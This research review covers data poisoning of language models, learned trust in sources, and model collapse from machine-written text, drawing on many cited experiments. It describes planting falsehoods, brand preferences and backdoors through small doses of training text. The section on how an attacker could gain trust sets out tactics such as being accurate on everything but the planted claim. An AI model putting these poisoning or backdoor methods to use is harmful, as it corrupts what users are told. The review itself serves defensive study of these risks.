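In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of the training tokens, one million out of 100 billion, with misinformation about vaccines. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, harmful completions in response to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks stayed the same. A developer who relied on those benchmarks would not have noticed the attack, though the researchers also proposed a way to screen a model's answers.

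This is the best evidence that a very small share of a corpus can make a model more harmful without a trigger. But the effect is modest, and the figure counts harmful completions overall, not answers to one particular question. A 4.8% rise could come from slight shifts in many answers or complete changes in a few. The 0.001% dose is a share of all training text, on every subject. A million tokens of misinformation could therefore make up most of the text on a narrow question about vaccines, or be far outnumbered by thousands of accurate pages on a common one.

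Graf and colleagues tested the widest range of doses. They trained five models, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on about 40 tokens of web text per parameter. The poison promoted Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus and Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair of brands, they repeated 40 short questions with answers until these made up 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of the tokens. They then measured how often the model preferred the promoted brand on 20 new questions. Clean models preferred it 52% to 55% of the time, and a dose of 0.1% raised this to between 71% and 74%.

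These results allow a comparison that the researchers did not make themselves. Because each model had a corpus in proportion to its size, a high dose in a small corpus contained about as many poisoned tokens as a low dose in a large one. Multiplying the doses by the sizes of the corpora gives four such matches:

| Poisoned tokens | Rise in the smaller model (points) | Rise in the larger model (points) |
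|---|---|---|
| About 0.27 million | 9.5 (65M parameters) | 11.1 (709M) |
| About 0.56 million | 16.0 (150M) | 11.2 (1.3B) |
| About 2.7 million | 18.6 (65M) | 17.6 (709M) |
| About 5.6 million | 20.1 (150M) | 18.7 (1.3B) |

The larger corpora were 9 to 11 times the size of the smaller ones, yet in three of the four matches the effects were within two points of each other. The effects could differ much more when the poisoned share was equal, as when a dose of 0.001% raised the preference by 3.0 points in the smallest model and 11.2 in the largest. For these brands, the number of poisoned tokens predicted the effect better than their share of the corpus did.

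This extends the security researchers' finding to a planted preference without a trigger, but it is weak evidence about facts. The clean models had almost no preference between the brands, so the poison had little to overcome. The web has no agreed answer to whether Citroën is better than Renault, and perhaps few pages compare them in the way the test questions do. The larger models may also have learned more from each example, which would hide some of the effect of dilution. The number of passages was not small either, since 0.27 million tokens comes to roughly 5,000 passages of about 40 words each.

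Smaller numbers have changed models' factual answers in continual pretraining. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight existing models, with 0.5 billion to 48 billion parameters, on statements that named the wrong capital for a country. After 1,000 statements per country, the models favoured the false capital in 96% to 100% of direct tests. The two small models tested with 500 statements per country each still favoured the true capital in 15 of 33 cases.

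They also tested a real falsehood with fewer documents. Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20 claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had actually taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 over deliberately lit fires. After a model was trained on 100 short passages from such posts, 15 of its 36 answers about the fires included claims of arson arrests, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral text and 3 of 36 after corrected posts. The passages made up 1.76% of a training run of only 256,000 tokens, so they came late in the model's training and in concentrated form. As with the altered facts that Churina and colleagues used, recent text had more influence than a much larger amount of older text. The same 100 passages scattered through a full pretraining corpus might have had no visible effect.

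### What survives post-training

Most people use models that have gone through post-training, so an attack has to survive it to matter to them. Graf and colleagues tuned their poisoned models on clean examples of safe and helpful conversation. The table gives the rise in preference for the planted brand, in percentage points, before and after this tuning:

| Parameters | 0.001% poison | 0.01% poison | 0.1% poison | Effect remaining at 0.1% |
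|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65M | 3.0 → 1.8 | 9.5 → 5.5 | 18.6 → 7.4 | 40% |
| 150M | 4.7 → 3.1 | 16.0 → 5.3 | 20.1 → 5.6 | 28% |
| 260M | 6.5 → 4.2 | 15.1 → 2.9 | 19.6 → 4.9 | 25% |
| 709M | 11.1 → 1.5 | 17.6 → 2.7 | 20.7 → 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3B | 11.2 → 2.3 | 18.7 → 3.3 | 19.0 → 2.6 | 14% |

The larger models kept much less of the effect. After tuning, a hundred times as much poison made almost no difference in the largest model (2.6 points against 2.3). With only three pairs of brands and 20 questions per pair, differences this small could be due to chance.

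The format of the poison also mattered. The figures in the table come from passages formatted as conversations between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily spot. When Graf and colleagues removed the labels, leaving ordinary prose, the poison worked almost as well before tuning. After tuning, it had no measurable effect on the two largest models, with changes of 0.1 and −0.3 points at the highest dose. A fabricated majority made of articles and comments would look more like the unlabeled prose.

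Less reassuringly, Zhang and colleagues found that planted preferences and false facts survived two stages of post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters, well above the largest that Graf and colleagues trained. The poison Zhang's team used imitated chatbot conversations, and the two teams used different post-training data, so either factor might explain the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues also found that a backdoor meant to make models comply with harmful requests did not survive, while the gibberish backdoor did, so survival depends on the behaviour as well as the dose.

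Some backdoors appear to become more persistent as models grow. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in models of 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters, then put the models through several stages of clean post-training. The backdoors survived, and more strongly in the larger models, even though every size had trained on the same amount of text. On inputs without the trigger, the poisoned models performed about as well as clean ones.

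This is the opposite of what Graf and colleagues found for brands, and competition may again explain the difference. Clean post-training examples do not contain the trigger, so training on them does little to change how the model responds to it. But many of them answer ordinary questions in a careful, balanced way, and a question about which car to buy resembles those, so the same training may weaken a planted brand preference. When Souly and colleagues used post-training examples that directly opposed the German backdoor, the backdoor faded quickly. No one has yet tested this explanation by planting a backdoor and a belief in the same model and comparing how each fades.

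### Count against share

When no other training text competes with the poison, there is strong evidence that its effect depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the corpus. This evidence covers backdoors in pretraining and fine-tuning, several model families and corpora of very different sizes. The brand preferences that Graf and colleagues studied fit the same pattern, at least before post-training. For contested facts, the evidence suggests that share matters more. In experiments by Churina and colleagues and by Krestnikov, models adopted a falsehood more often as its share of the training text grew.

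But in both of those experiments, raising the share of false text also meant more false documents and fewer true ones, so we can't tell which change mattered. Zhang and colleagues and Alber and colleagues measured their doses as a share of the whole corpus, so the ratio of false to true text on each question is unknown. Tian and Rizoiu varied the number of false statements per fact, but not the number of competing true statements in the same training.

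The missing experiment would separately vary the number of planted documents, the number of honest documents on the same question, and the size of the rest of the corpus. Researchers could do this with invented subjects, because they would write every document about them. They could hold the planted documents at 250 and train models from scratch with 20, 250, 2,500 or 20,000 honest ones. If models match frequencies on the question, the false answer should have a probability of about 93%, 50%, 9% and 1%, respectively. If only the number of planted documents matters, the four results should be similar. Repeating the runs in a corpus ten times as large, with the same documents about the invented subject, would show whether unrelated text dilutes a belief more than it dilutes a backdoor. The models would then need realistic post-training, since an effect that disappears there would not reach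 users.

If the success of poisoning depends on what share of the text about a question is false, 250 documents threaten only thinly covered subjects, and well-covered facts are safe from all but very large operations. If it depends only on the number of false documents, one person with a chatbot could write enough of them to make a model get even a well-documented fact wrong.

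## The case that models learn which sources to trust

Some authors are more accurate than others, so a model that can tell from a document's opening what kind of author wrote it will predict the rest better than one that only counts how many documents make each claim. Training therefore rewards a model for tracking reliability, even though nobody has labelled the text as true or false. If models do track reliability, their answers need not follow a majority made up of unreliable documents.

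Suppose that 700 documents give answer A to a question and 300 give answer B. Of these 1,000 documents, 750 are anonymous posts, 90% of which give A, and 250 are reference articles, 10% of which give A. A model that ignores the type of source does best by assigning A a probability of 0.7 everywhere, for an average loss of 0.611 nats. A model that assigns A a probability of 0.9 in posts and 0.1 in reference articles has an average loss of 0.325 nats, so training pushes the model to distinguish posts from reference articles.

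This doesn't by itself make the model answer B, because the model has also become better at predicting the false kind of text. Its answer depends on which kind the question resembles. If the model treats the question as the start of a reference article with probability w, it gives A the probability 0.9 − 0.8w. B becomes the more likely answer once w passes one half, even though only a quarter of the documents are reference articles. Post-training on careful answers could raise w for many questions without correcting each one.

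### Truth co-occurrence

In this example the cue is the type of document, but the claims themselves can also be cues. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose a *truth co-occurrence hypothesis*, which holds that true statements tend to appear together, as do false ones. A text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to later say that the Earth is flat, so a model that represents the first claim as false can better predict the second.

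In 2,913 Wikipedia articles in which annotators had labelled every mention of an event, mentions labelled "certain-false" tended to cluster in the same articles. They made up 2.1% of the mentions with a definite label. If they were scattered at random, two mentions from the same article would both be certain-false 0.044% of the time. The actual figure was 0.09%, about twice as high.

However, the clustering is weak. Once an article contains one false mention, the chance that another mention is false rises from 2.1% to only about 4.3%. The labels also record how the text presents an event, not whether the text is accurate. In the annotation scheme the corpus follows, an event is certainly false if the text presents it as not having happened, so an accurate report that a strike never took place would count as false. Misleading articles may cluster more strongly, but we can't tell from these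 labels.

### How a model could learn to separate true from false

Earlier research found that a linear classifier, which compares a weighted sum of a model's internal activations with a threshold, can separate true statements from false ones on many subjects. Ravfogel and colleagues built a toy model to show how training could produce such a *linear truth encoding*.

Each training text consisted of a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute, such as France, Paris, Churchill, British. In a fraction ρ of the texts both attributes were correct, and in the rest both were random. A model that can tell from the first pair which sort of text it has will predict the last token better. When there are many possible attributes, its average loss on that token falls by

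H(ρ) = −ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ).

The reduction in loss is 0.693 nats if half the texts are true and 0.056 nats if 99% are, so the incentive shrinks as falsehoods become rare but doesn't disappear.

A one-layer model trained on 99% true texts learned in two phases. It memorised the usual attribute of each subject within about 1,000 batches, and predicted that attribute even after a false first pair. The linear encoding appeared abruptly at around 7,500 batches, after about a million examples. At roughly the same time, the model began giving the usual attribute a lower probability in false texts. The encoding took longer to appear with 99.9% true texts and never appeared with 100%.

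The model looks up the attribute it has memorised for the first subject and compares it with the attribute in the text. The two contributions have opposite signs, so they largely cancel if the attributes match and leave a large remainder if they don't. A normalisation step then rescales the total to a fixed length, so a larger remainder shrinks the prediction for the second subject. The model therefore predicts confidently when the first subject's attributes match and spreads its probability over many attributes when they don't.

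Small transformers trained on pairs of English sentences, either both true or both false, went through the same two phases. In Llama-3-8B, a much larger model trained on ordinary text, the correct word in a factual sentence was about 4.5 times less likely when the two sentences before it were false rather than true. Shifting the model's activations along the direction that separates true from false sentences raised the probability of the correct word, even after false context. This suggests that large models also use some signal of this kind, though Ravfogel and colleagues do not expect the toy model's exact mechanism to apply to them.

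In the experiment, the "true" attribute is the one that appears most often with a subject in training, which limits how well this mechanism could protect a model. If planted documents outnumber honest ones on a question, the model memorises the planted answer, and the honest documents fail the comparison. The random errors also made detection easy, since no wrong attribute appeared often enough to compete with the right one. A model with this mechanism could discount an unreliable majority on one question only if the same documents, or others recognisably like them, contradict the majority on other questions.

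### Truthful personas

A model needs some way of grouping authors to carry trust over from one question to another. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) suggested in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that models group authors by shared features, such as formality and agreement on certain facts. The BBC and the *New York Times* are not right about everything, but they write in similar ways and agree on many things, so a model could represent both as examples of one truthful *persona*. It could then apply that persona to subjects on which it has seen little text from either outlet.

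Joshi and colleagues tested Alpaca, an early open chatbot, on questions from TruthfulQA. A linear classifier could partly predict whether the model's answer would be truthful from its activations on the question alone. The classifier's F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was about 65%. Since the classifier had no answer to examine, the researchers think it picked up the style of the question or false assumptions in it.

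They also fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest, which concerned unrelated facts. An automated judge rated 39% of its answers truthful before this training and 74% afterwards. Human ratings rose from 32% to 58%. Training on false answers lowered the automated rating to 10%. Training on true answers to only 20% of the questions raised truthfulness as much as training on 80%, which fits the idea that fine-tuning selects an existing persona rather than teaching new facts.

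But part of the gain may have come from the benchmark's design, since many of its questions contain a false assumption and a model can improve by learning to say "no". On a separate set of misconceptions, training on true answers raised truthfulness only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Training on false answers had a much clearer effect, lowering it to 31%. An untruthful persona seems to have carried over between the two sets more readily than a truthful one.

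A controlled experiment with arithmetic gives better evidence about the cause. Joshi and colleagues invented operators, each with a true and a false meaning (addition and subtraction, for example), and trained small models from scratch on equations signed by different authors. In one corpus, two authors used the true meaning at least 80% of the time for every operator, and two others used it at most 20% of the time. In another, each author was truthful about different operators. A classifier could reliably predict whether a model's next answer would be true, but only if the model was trained on the first corpus. Models could also extend an author's truthfulness to operators they had not seen that author use, but again only when the corpus included a group of truthful authors. This kind of trust therefore depends on the corpus containing authors who are reliable across subjects.

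### Tests of learning from sources with a record

A model that can recognise unreliable text may still learn just as much from it. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested directly whether models learn less from unreliable sources. They took questions and answers about 4,000 famous people and replaced most of the names with meaningless aliases. Separate definitions linked aliases to people, for example "xyz" to Cleopatra. Each definition opened with one of two random strings, which stood for two sources. One source's definitions always fitted the answers in the training data, and the other's never did.

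After fine-tuning a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on this material, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained it on definitions of new aliases with no questions attached. Nothing at this stage rewarded the model for favouring either source, and it learned to predict the text of both equally well. Yet it answered later questions about the new aliases better when the definition came from the source with the good record. They call this *implicit meta-learning*, because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later text. For the reliable source, the parameter update that helped the model predict a definition was closer in direction to the update that helped it answer the related questions, which may explain the result.

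The effect was small but statistically significant. It appeared in several model families and grew with model size, from about 1 billion parameters upwards. But it weakened as batches grew. It almost disappeared when the whole dataset formed one batch, although the models also learned less in general in that case. Since developers pretrain with large batches, the strength of the effect in pretraining is hard to predict.

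The degree of a source's reliability also matters. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2023) includes an experiment in which two invented news outlets gave conflicting descriptions of 60 fictitious chatbots. For 40 of them, the training data also contained unattributed descriptions that agreed with one outlet or the other. The researchers then asked GPT-3 about the remaining 20.

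| Share of unattributed descriptions that agreed with TechNews | Answers that followed TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

When a source was right 75% of the time, the model followed it in 92% of cases, much as greedy decoding turns a 75% probability into a near-certain answer. This test covered only recall of the descriptions. Berglund and colleagues also asked models to behave as the more reliable source had described, but early results were inconclusive.

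Writing style can also affect which source a model trusts. Li and colleagues gave 1,000 invented people two conflicting sets of biographies in different styles and fine-tuned Llama 2-7B on both. The model favoured the newspaper version over the novel version in 63.9% of comparisons and over the social media version in 60.7%, where 50% would mean no preference. The preference for newspapers over novels remained when the test sentences read like a novel, so it didn't come from matching their style.

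They explain these preferences by a *consistency hypothesis*: a model comes to favour features of text that usually accompany claims supported by the rest of the data. To test it, they invented two groups of newspapers that disagreed about everyone. For some people, extra biographies with no source supported one group's version. For others, there was only one biography from each group, which left a tie. When the extra biographies favoured the two groups equally, the model showed no preference in the tied cases. The more they favoured one group, the more the model preferred that group's claims in those cases.

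This is close to what a model would need to resist a false majority, but in the same experiment the preference for newspapers itself depended on which source most of the extra biographies supported. It disappeared when Li and colleagues had the biographies support newspapers and novels equally, and it reversed when the biographies supported the novels nine to one.

The same is true of the other two experiments, in which a reliable source was one that agreed with the rest of the training data. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories or common misunderstandings could therefore give bad sources a good record. An attacker who dominates one question would have little effect on a record based on thousands of other questions, so trust learned from the whole web should be harder to reverse than trust learned from a small synthetic dataset. But all three experiments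 fine-tuned models that are now old (GPT-3, Pythia and Llama 2). They show that this kind of learning can happen, but they don't measure how much it affects pretraining today.

### When repetition outweighs the source

More recent models do have source preferences, at least when documents in their input disagree. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, released in 2024 or 2025. Each model saw two tables about a fictional person, place or product that differed in one detail, and had to choose between the two answers. The researchers compared the probabilities it gave the answers with and without invented sources attached to the tables. The models favoured government agencies most, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users, and 11 of the 13 preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual.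 Because the sources didn't exist, the models must have learned these preferences for whole types of source.

Schuster and colleagues then set one government table against repeated information from social media, the least trusted type:

| Social media side of the conflict | Average shift in preference (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two users | 33.9 |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 |
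| One table attributed to both users | 6.2 |

Whenever the social media table appeared twice, all the models switched to the social media version. When a single table named both users, they kept the government's version. Repeating the text mattered far more than adding a second user, though a careful reader would give more weight to the second user. Instructing the models to judge the sources' credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original ranking of the sources.

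Retraining worked better. The team fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B to give the same answers when a table was repeated as the original model gave without the repetition, and added an instruction to consider credibility. In conflicts between government and social media, this cut the effect of repetition from 33.2 points to 7.2. In conflicts between government and unattributed tables, the effect fell from 45.9 points to 9.6, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government. The training examples involved only newspapers and private individuals, so the remedy extended to new types of source. The repeated tables were exact copies, which a search system could have deleted, so it is unknown whether the remedy extends to paraphrases.

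These results apply most directly to retrieval, where several pages with the same claim can end up in one input. They don't show that repetition in training overrides source preferences in the same way. A repeated table in the input gives the model more text to copy from, whereas a repeated document in training changes the parameters, usually with much other text between the copies. Deduplication would also remove most exact copies before training. The results are still relevant to training because they show that a model can learn to prefer institutions and yet fail to use that preference when a weaker source takes up more space, so a source preference is not evidence that a model will resist a fabricated majority.

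Other recent tests support the same conclusion. Across 13 models, *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a source's popularity changed answers more than its reliability did, though both effects were small. Some models make poor use of reliability even when the input states it. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), Qwen3-32B followed wrong hints at similar rates whether the source was described as 20% or 90% reliable, while a Gemma model followed them 1.3% of the time at 20% and 58.6% of the time at 90%. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) found that two models moved towards a predictor's answer even when the input described the predictor as right 0% of the time.

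It is also unclear where models' preferences for particular news outlets come from. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) counted how often public training corpora mention an outlet together with the phrase "journalistic standards", and the counts did not match the models' rankings. One phrase is a crude measure of reputation, but the result does not support the idea that models simply absorb what the web says about each outlet.

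### How an attacker could gain trust

If models learn to trust certain features of text, an attacker can imitate them. A chatbot can write like a newspaper as easily as like a forum user, and without spelling mistakes. An attacker could also use the names of respected institutions. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) found that models which process both images and text associate news brands with different levels of credibility, and warns that someone could use a trusted brand to make dubious content seem credible. Using such names may add little, though, since *Believe It or Not* found that the apparent credibility of the people and institutions in synthetic documents barely affected how well a model absorbed a false fact.

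Accuracy is harder to imitate than style, but an attacker can be accurate about everything except the target. Suppose that reliable sources get 95% of their claims right and unreliable ones 50%, and that a model begins by treating the two as equally likely. After ten correct claims, the odds that the source is reliable are

(0.95 / 0.50)¹⁰ ≈ 613 to 1.

If the eleventh claim is the planted one and the model has no other evidence about it, the model would assign it a nearly 95% probability of being true. The mechanism that lets a model discount careless falsehoods would here make it more likely to accept a carefully planted one.

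Krasheninnikov and colleagues varied how often a source was right, which came close to putting true claims and a planted falsehood in the same document, though none of these experiments did exactly that. When one source was right for 95% of the people and the other was wrong for 95%, the model absorbed the reliable source's false definitions more than the unreliable source's true ones, even though the questions and answers in its training data contradicted the false definitions.

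An attacker may not need to build up a record of reliability. In the same study, the model learned definitions from a source it had not seen before. When the researchers asked directly who an alias referred to, the model did better on these definitions than on those from the source with the perfect record. They could not explain this, and the model did better on the reliable source's definitions when they trained it on all the material together. If the result holds more widely, an attacker could avoid the harm of a bad record by giving every document a new name, since having no record would be only a small disadvantage.

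Learned trust should therefore work best against crude operations. A network of sites that publishes falsehoods on hundreds of well-covered subjects repeatedly contradicts the honest majority, and a model could learn to predict its pages without relying on their claims in other contexts. The printer company's 70 invented reviewers provide no such pattern to learn, because each writes only once, in a plausible style, and may say nothing false about anything else.

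## The case that machine-written text erodes rare truths without an attacker

All the attacks described so far, including the invented printer reviews, require someone who wants to change what models say. In *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, Xie and Hu (2026) distinguish model collapse from data poisoning because model collapse requires no such intent. If it happens on the web, people who publish chatbot answers in good faith could gradually cause later models to lose rare claims, including true ones.

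### How a rare claim disappears

The earlier calculation, in which an answer found in 1% of documents had a 37% chance of disappearing, extends to any rare claim. If a model reproduces a claim's share p exactly and the next model learns only from n documents that the first one wrote, the chance that none of them contains the claim is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

For p = 0.001 and n = 1,000, the risk is again 37%. For small p the formula is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, so the risk depends mainly on np, the expected number of copies. The risk is about 5% with three expected copies and less than 0.01% with ten, so the losses fall almost entirely on claims that were already rare.

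A claim that survives one generation can still disappear in the next, and the risk is again 37% if only one of the 1,000 documents contains it. The chance that it has disappeared rises to about 53% after two generations, 73% after five and 84% after ten. When it survives, it tends to become more common by luck, so its average frequency across all cases stays at 0.1%.

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) showed that this process must end with a single claim. The chance that a given claim is the last one left equals its original share of the documents, whether or not the claim is true. A claim found in 70% of the documents has a 70% chance of being the last one left, and a claim found in 0.1% has a 1 in 1,000 chance.

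Real models add errors of their own. A model may be unable to represent the data, as when someone fits a single bell curve to measurements with two peaks. Training may also settle on an imperfect fit even when the model could represent the data and has plenty of it. The next model learns these errors and adds more. Shumailov and colleagues proved that when each generation fits a bell curve to a fixed number of samples from the previous curve, the curve's width shrinks to zero while its expected distance from the original data grows without limit. They call the loss of rare items *early collapse* and the stage when the output bears little resemblance to the original data *late collapse*.

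### How the commonest claim gains

A chatbot's settings can favour the majority answer, although sampling alone leaves each claim's expected share unchanged. Many systems have a *temperature*, which controls how randomly they choose tokens. Temperature τ raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, a 70/30 split becomes 0.49 to 0.09 before rescaling and 84% to 16% after. If the next model learns only from that output and writes at the same temperature, the majority answer rises to 97%, and one generation later to 99.9%. With greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, the minority answer disappears in the first generation.

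Nobody in this chain has to prefer the majority answer. Xie and Hu describe the same effect in research on model collapse, where low temperatures and sampling rules that allow only the most likely tokens remove rare content from the generated text, which then becomes the next training set.

### The experiment with OPT-125m

Shumailov and colleagues tested these ideas on OPT-125m, an open model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles cut into blocks of 64 tokens. The model then continued every block for another 64 tokens. These continuations formed an artificial dataset as large as the original, and the researchers trained the next generation on it. They ran each experiment five times and published sample outputs up to the ninth generation.

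Fine-tuning on real text lowered the model's perplexity from 115 to 34. In one setting, later generations trained without any of the original text. The paper gives the loss in performance as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which could mean a rise from 20 to 28 or a rise of 20 to 28 points. Even a 28-point rise would have brought perplexity only to about 62, far below the initial 115. In the other setting, the researchers included a random 10% of the original data in every generation, and performance declined only slightly.

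The sample outputs look worse than these averages. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first generation trained on artificial text wrote about St. Peter's Basilica in Rome and another in Buenos Aires. The fifth generation produced a long list of languages, and the ninth listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Later generations wrote more text that the original model gave a high probability, along with some that it would almost never have produced. Penalising repetition did not help and doubled perplexity.

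The narrowing was probably faster because the models generated text by beam search, which tracks the five most probable continuations and so favours common phrasing, much as a low temperature does. In the setting with the larger decline, each new dataset also replaced the previous one. The web differs because people's old pages do not all vanish when a new model comes out.

### Keeping the original text

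In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when old text stays in the training data. They trained models of 9 million to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of simple children's stories. Each generation of models produced a new dataset of the same size. The next generation was trained either on that dataset alone or on all the data so far, including the original stories.

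When new stories replaced old ones, the loss on real test stories rose from generation to generation at every model size. When new stories were added to the old ones, the loss stayed level or fell. The larger amount of training text does not explain the difference, because in a control experiment models still got worse, though more slowly, when a purely synthetic dataset grew at the same rate. With replacement, the loss also rose faster at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1.0. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories, so the experiment shows the value of keeping a fixed original dataset, even one written by models.

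Gerstgrasser and colleagues then proved a bound for a simpler learner, linear regression. Each generation estimates d coefficients from T examples. The labels of these examples come from the previous generation's estimate plus random noise with variance σ². With replacement, the expected error after n generations is

σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n.

With accumulation, it is

σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²).

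The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. It stays bounded because the examples from generation i make up only 1/i of the data when they arrive, and squaring the error turns this into 1/i². The table gives the error relative to the first generation:

| Generation | Each dataset replaces the last | Synthetic data only, in growing amounts | All data accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
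| 5 | 5 | 2.28 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

The bound depends on the assumptions that the true relationship has the same form as the model, that every generation adds the same number of examples, and that nobody deletes the originals. The noise must also be independent and average zero. Text sampled at low temperature doesn't meet the zero-average condition, because its errors all lean towards the common answer.

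A bound on average error does not protect every rare item. When the team trained image generators on photographs of faces, accumulation slowed the rise in error but did not stop it. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but no longer seemed to include details such as glasses.

The same could happen to a rare claim. If one of 1,000 original documents contains it, that document stays in the corpus when new text is added to the old. But if nine later batches of 1,000 machine-written documents never repeat the claim, it appears in only one document out of 10,000. Chang and colleagues' work on invented facts suggests that a model cannot build up knowledge of a fact whose appearances are too far apart in training. A claim could therefore remain in the corpus and still disappear from the model.

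### A floor that more data cannot lower

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, answered that mixing in real data does not solve the problem. They also analysed linear regression, but with synthetic examples that follow a somewhat wrong rule. If s is the synthetic share of n training examples and c² measures how far the wrong rule's labels are from the true ones, the error is approximately

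σ²d/n + s²c².

Only the first term shrinks as the training set grows. Dohmatob and colleagues call this *strong model collapse*, because beyond some point larger training sets stop improving the model. Giving synthetic examples less weight reduces the second term but removes it only if their weight falls to zero, and the developer would have to know which examples are synthetic.

According to the abstract, a synthetic share of 1% can be enough. This is correct but easy to misread, because the floor is c² times the square of the share, so it drops from 0.25c² at 50% to 0.0001c² at 1%. If σ² and c² both equal 1, the floor at 1% becomes the larger part of the error only with more than 10,000 examples per coefficient.

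Their experiment with language models supports a weaker claim. They trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model on children's stories, used it to write more stories, and trained new models on mixtures of the original and generated stories. Even moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed the improvement from additional data. The researchers expect the improvement to stop eventually, but this is a prediction from their theory.

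Dohmatob and colleagues define synthetic data as any data whose distribution differs from the real one, so human-written misconceptions and planted falsehoods would create the same kind of floor. Machine-written text that matched the real distribution would not create one.

### What counts as collapse

The two teams' results are compatible. After 100 generations of accumulation, the error is 1.63 times the first model's, whereas 100 times as much real data would have reduced it to about one hundredth of the first model's. Gerstgrasser and colleagues don't count this as collapse, because they define collapse as error that grows without limit. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) defines it as error much larger than the same amount of natural data would give, and by that definition the models collapsed.

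In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025), Schaeffer and colleagues argue that researchers use "model collapse" to mean incompatible things. Gerstgrasser and colleagues had already counted four meanings, including unlimited error, convergence on a few kinds of output and the amplification of artefacts from earlier models. Schaeffer and colleagues add that researchers often leave out how long collapse would take. In the simple sampling process, the expected number of generations before only one claim remains is proportional to the sample size multiplied by the entropy, a measure of how varied the original claims are. They write that, taken at face value, this makes total collapse "virtually no present threat".

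But rare claims can disappear long before that. If 1,000 documents are spread evenly over 1,000 claims, it takes thousands of generations to reach a single claim, but about 370 claims vanish in the first generation. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that how quickly rare content disappears is a separate question, but that question matters more for rare truths.

In a theoretical paper, *Learning from Synthetic Data*, Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026) studied a learner that cannot tell natural examples from synthetic ones. In every round, a share α of its new data is synthetic. When the learner estimates an average by weighting all examples equally, the variance of its estimate falls roughly in proportion to 1/t after t rounds if α is at most one half. Above one half, it falls more slowly, in proportion to 1/t²⁽¹⁻ᵅ⁾. At 75% synthetic data, 100 rounds reduce the variance to roughly a tenth,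 compared with roughly a hundredth when there is no synthetic data.

Amin and colleagues also found a classification problem in which the standard method, choosing the rule that makes the fewest errors on the training data, can stop improving once more than half of the new labels come from earlier models. Other algorithms can learn the correct rule at any level of contamination if computing power is unlimited. However, the theory lets these algorithms consult the source of the false labels, which is the learner's own earlier models. A learner has no known source to consult for an attacker's documents.

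Wu and colleagues examined groups of models that learn from one another. Error stays under control if every model receives information, directly or through other models, from a stable source such as natural data. In one example, a model with access to a stable source still collapses because it also learns from a second model that trains only on its own output. The outcome therefore depends on how much natural text remains available and how much machine-written text is mixed in with it.

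### How much of the web is machine-written

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimated this for the web pages that Common Crawl collects. They ran software detectors on 5.1 million pages sampled from 71 snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. The detectors miss some machine-written text and wrongly flag some human text. The researchers measured the false alarms on snapshots from before 2022, when almost none of the text could have come from a chatbot, and the misses on collections of text with known authorship.

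The correction matters. If a detector flags a share f of pages, catches a share r of machine-written ones and wrongly flags a share a of the others, the true share is

(f − a)/(r − a).

The main detector wrongly flagged 4.5% of human-written English pages and caught about 72.5% of fully machine-written English text. If it flagged 25% of pages, about 30% would actually be machine-written. It wrongly flagged 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language, so without a correction, most of its early detections among those pages would have been false. Visokay and colleagues therefore estimated error rates separately for different kinds of page and carried the uncertainty through to their results.

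They estimate that in August 2026 about 24% of crawlable pages contained text that a model had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. It differed greatly between parts of the web:

| Pages in August 2026 | Share with machine-written or machine-edited text |
|---|---|
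| On the most central sites | 11.6% |
| On the least central sites | 27.5% |
| In English only | 32.8% |
| With no English | 17.0% |
| On .com sites | 29.5% |
| On .edu sites | 6.1% |
| On .gov sites | 5.8% |

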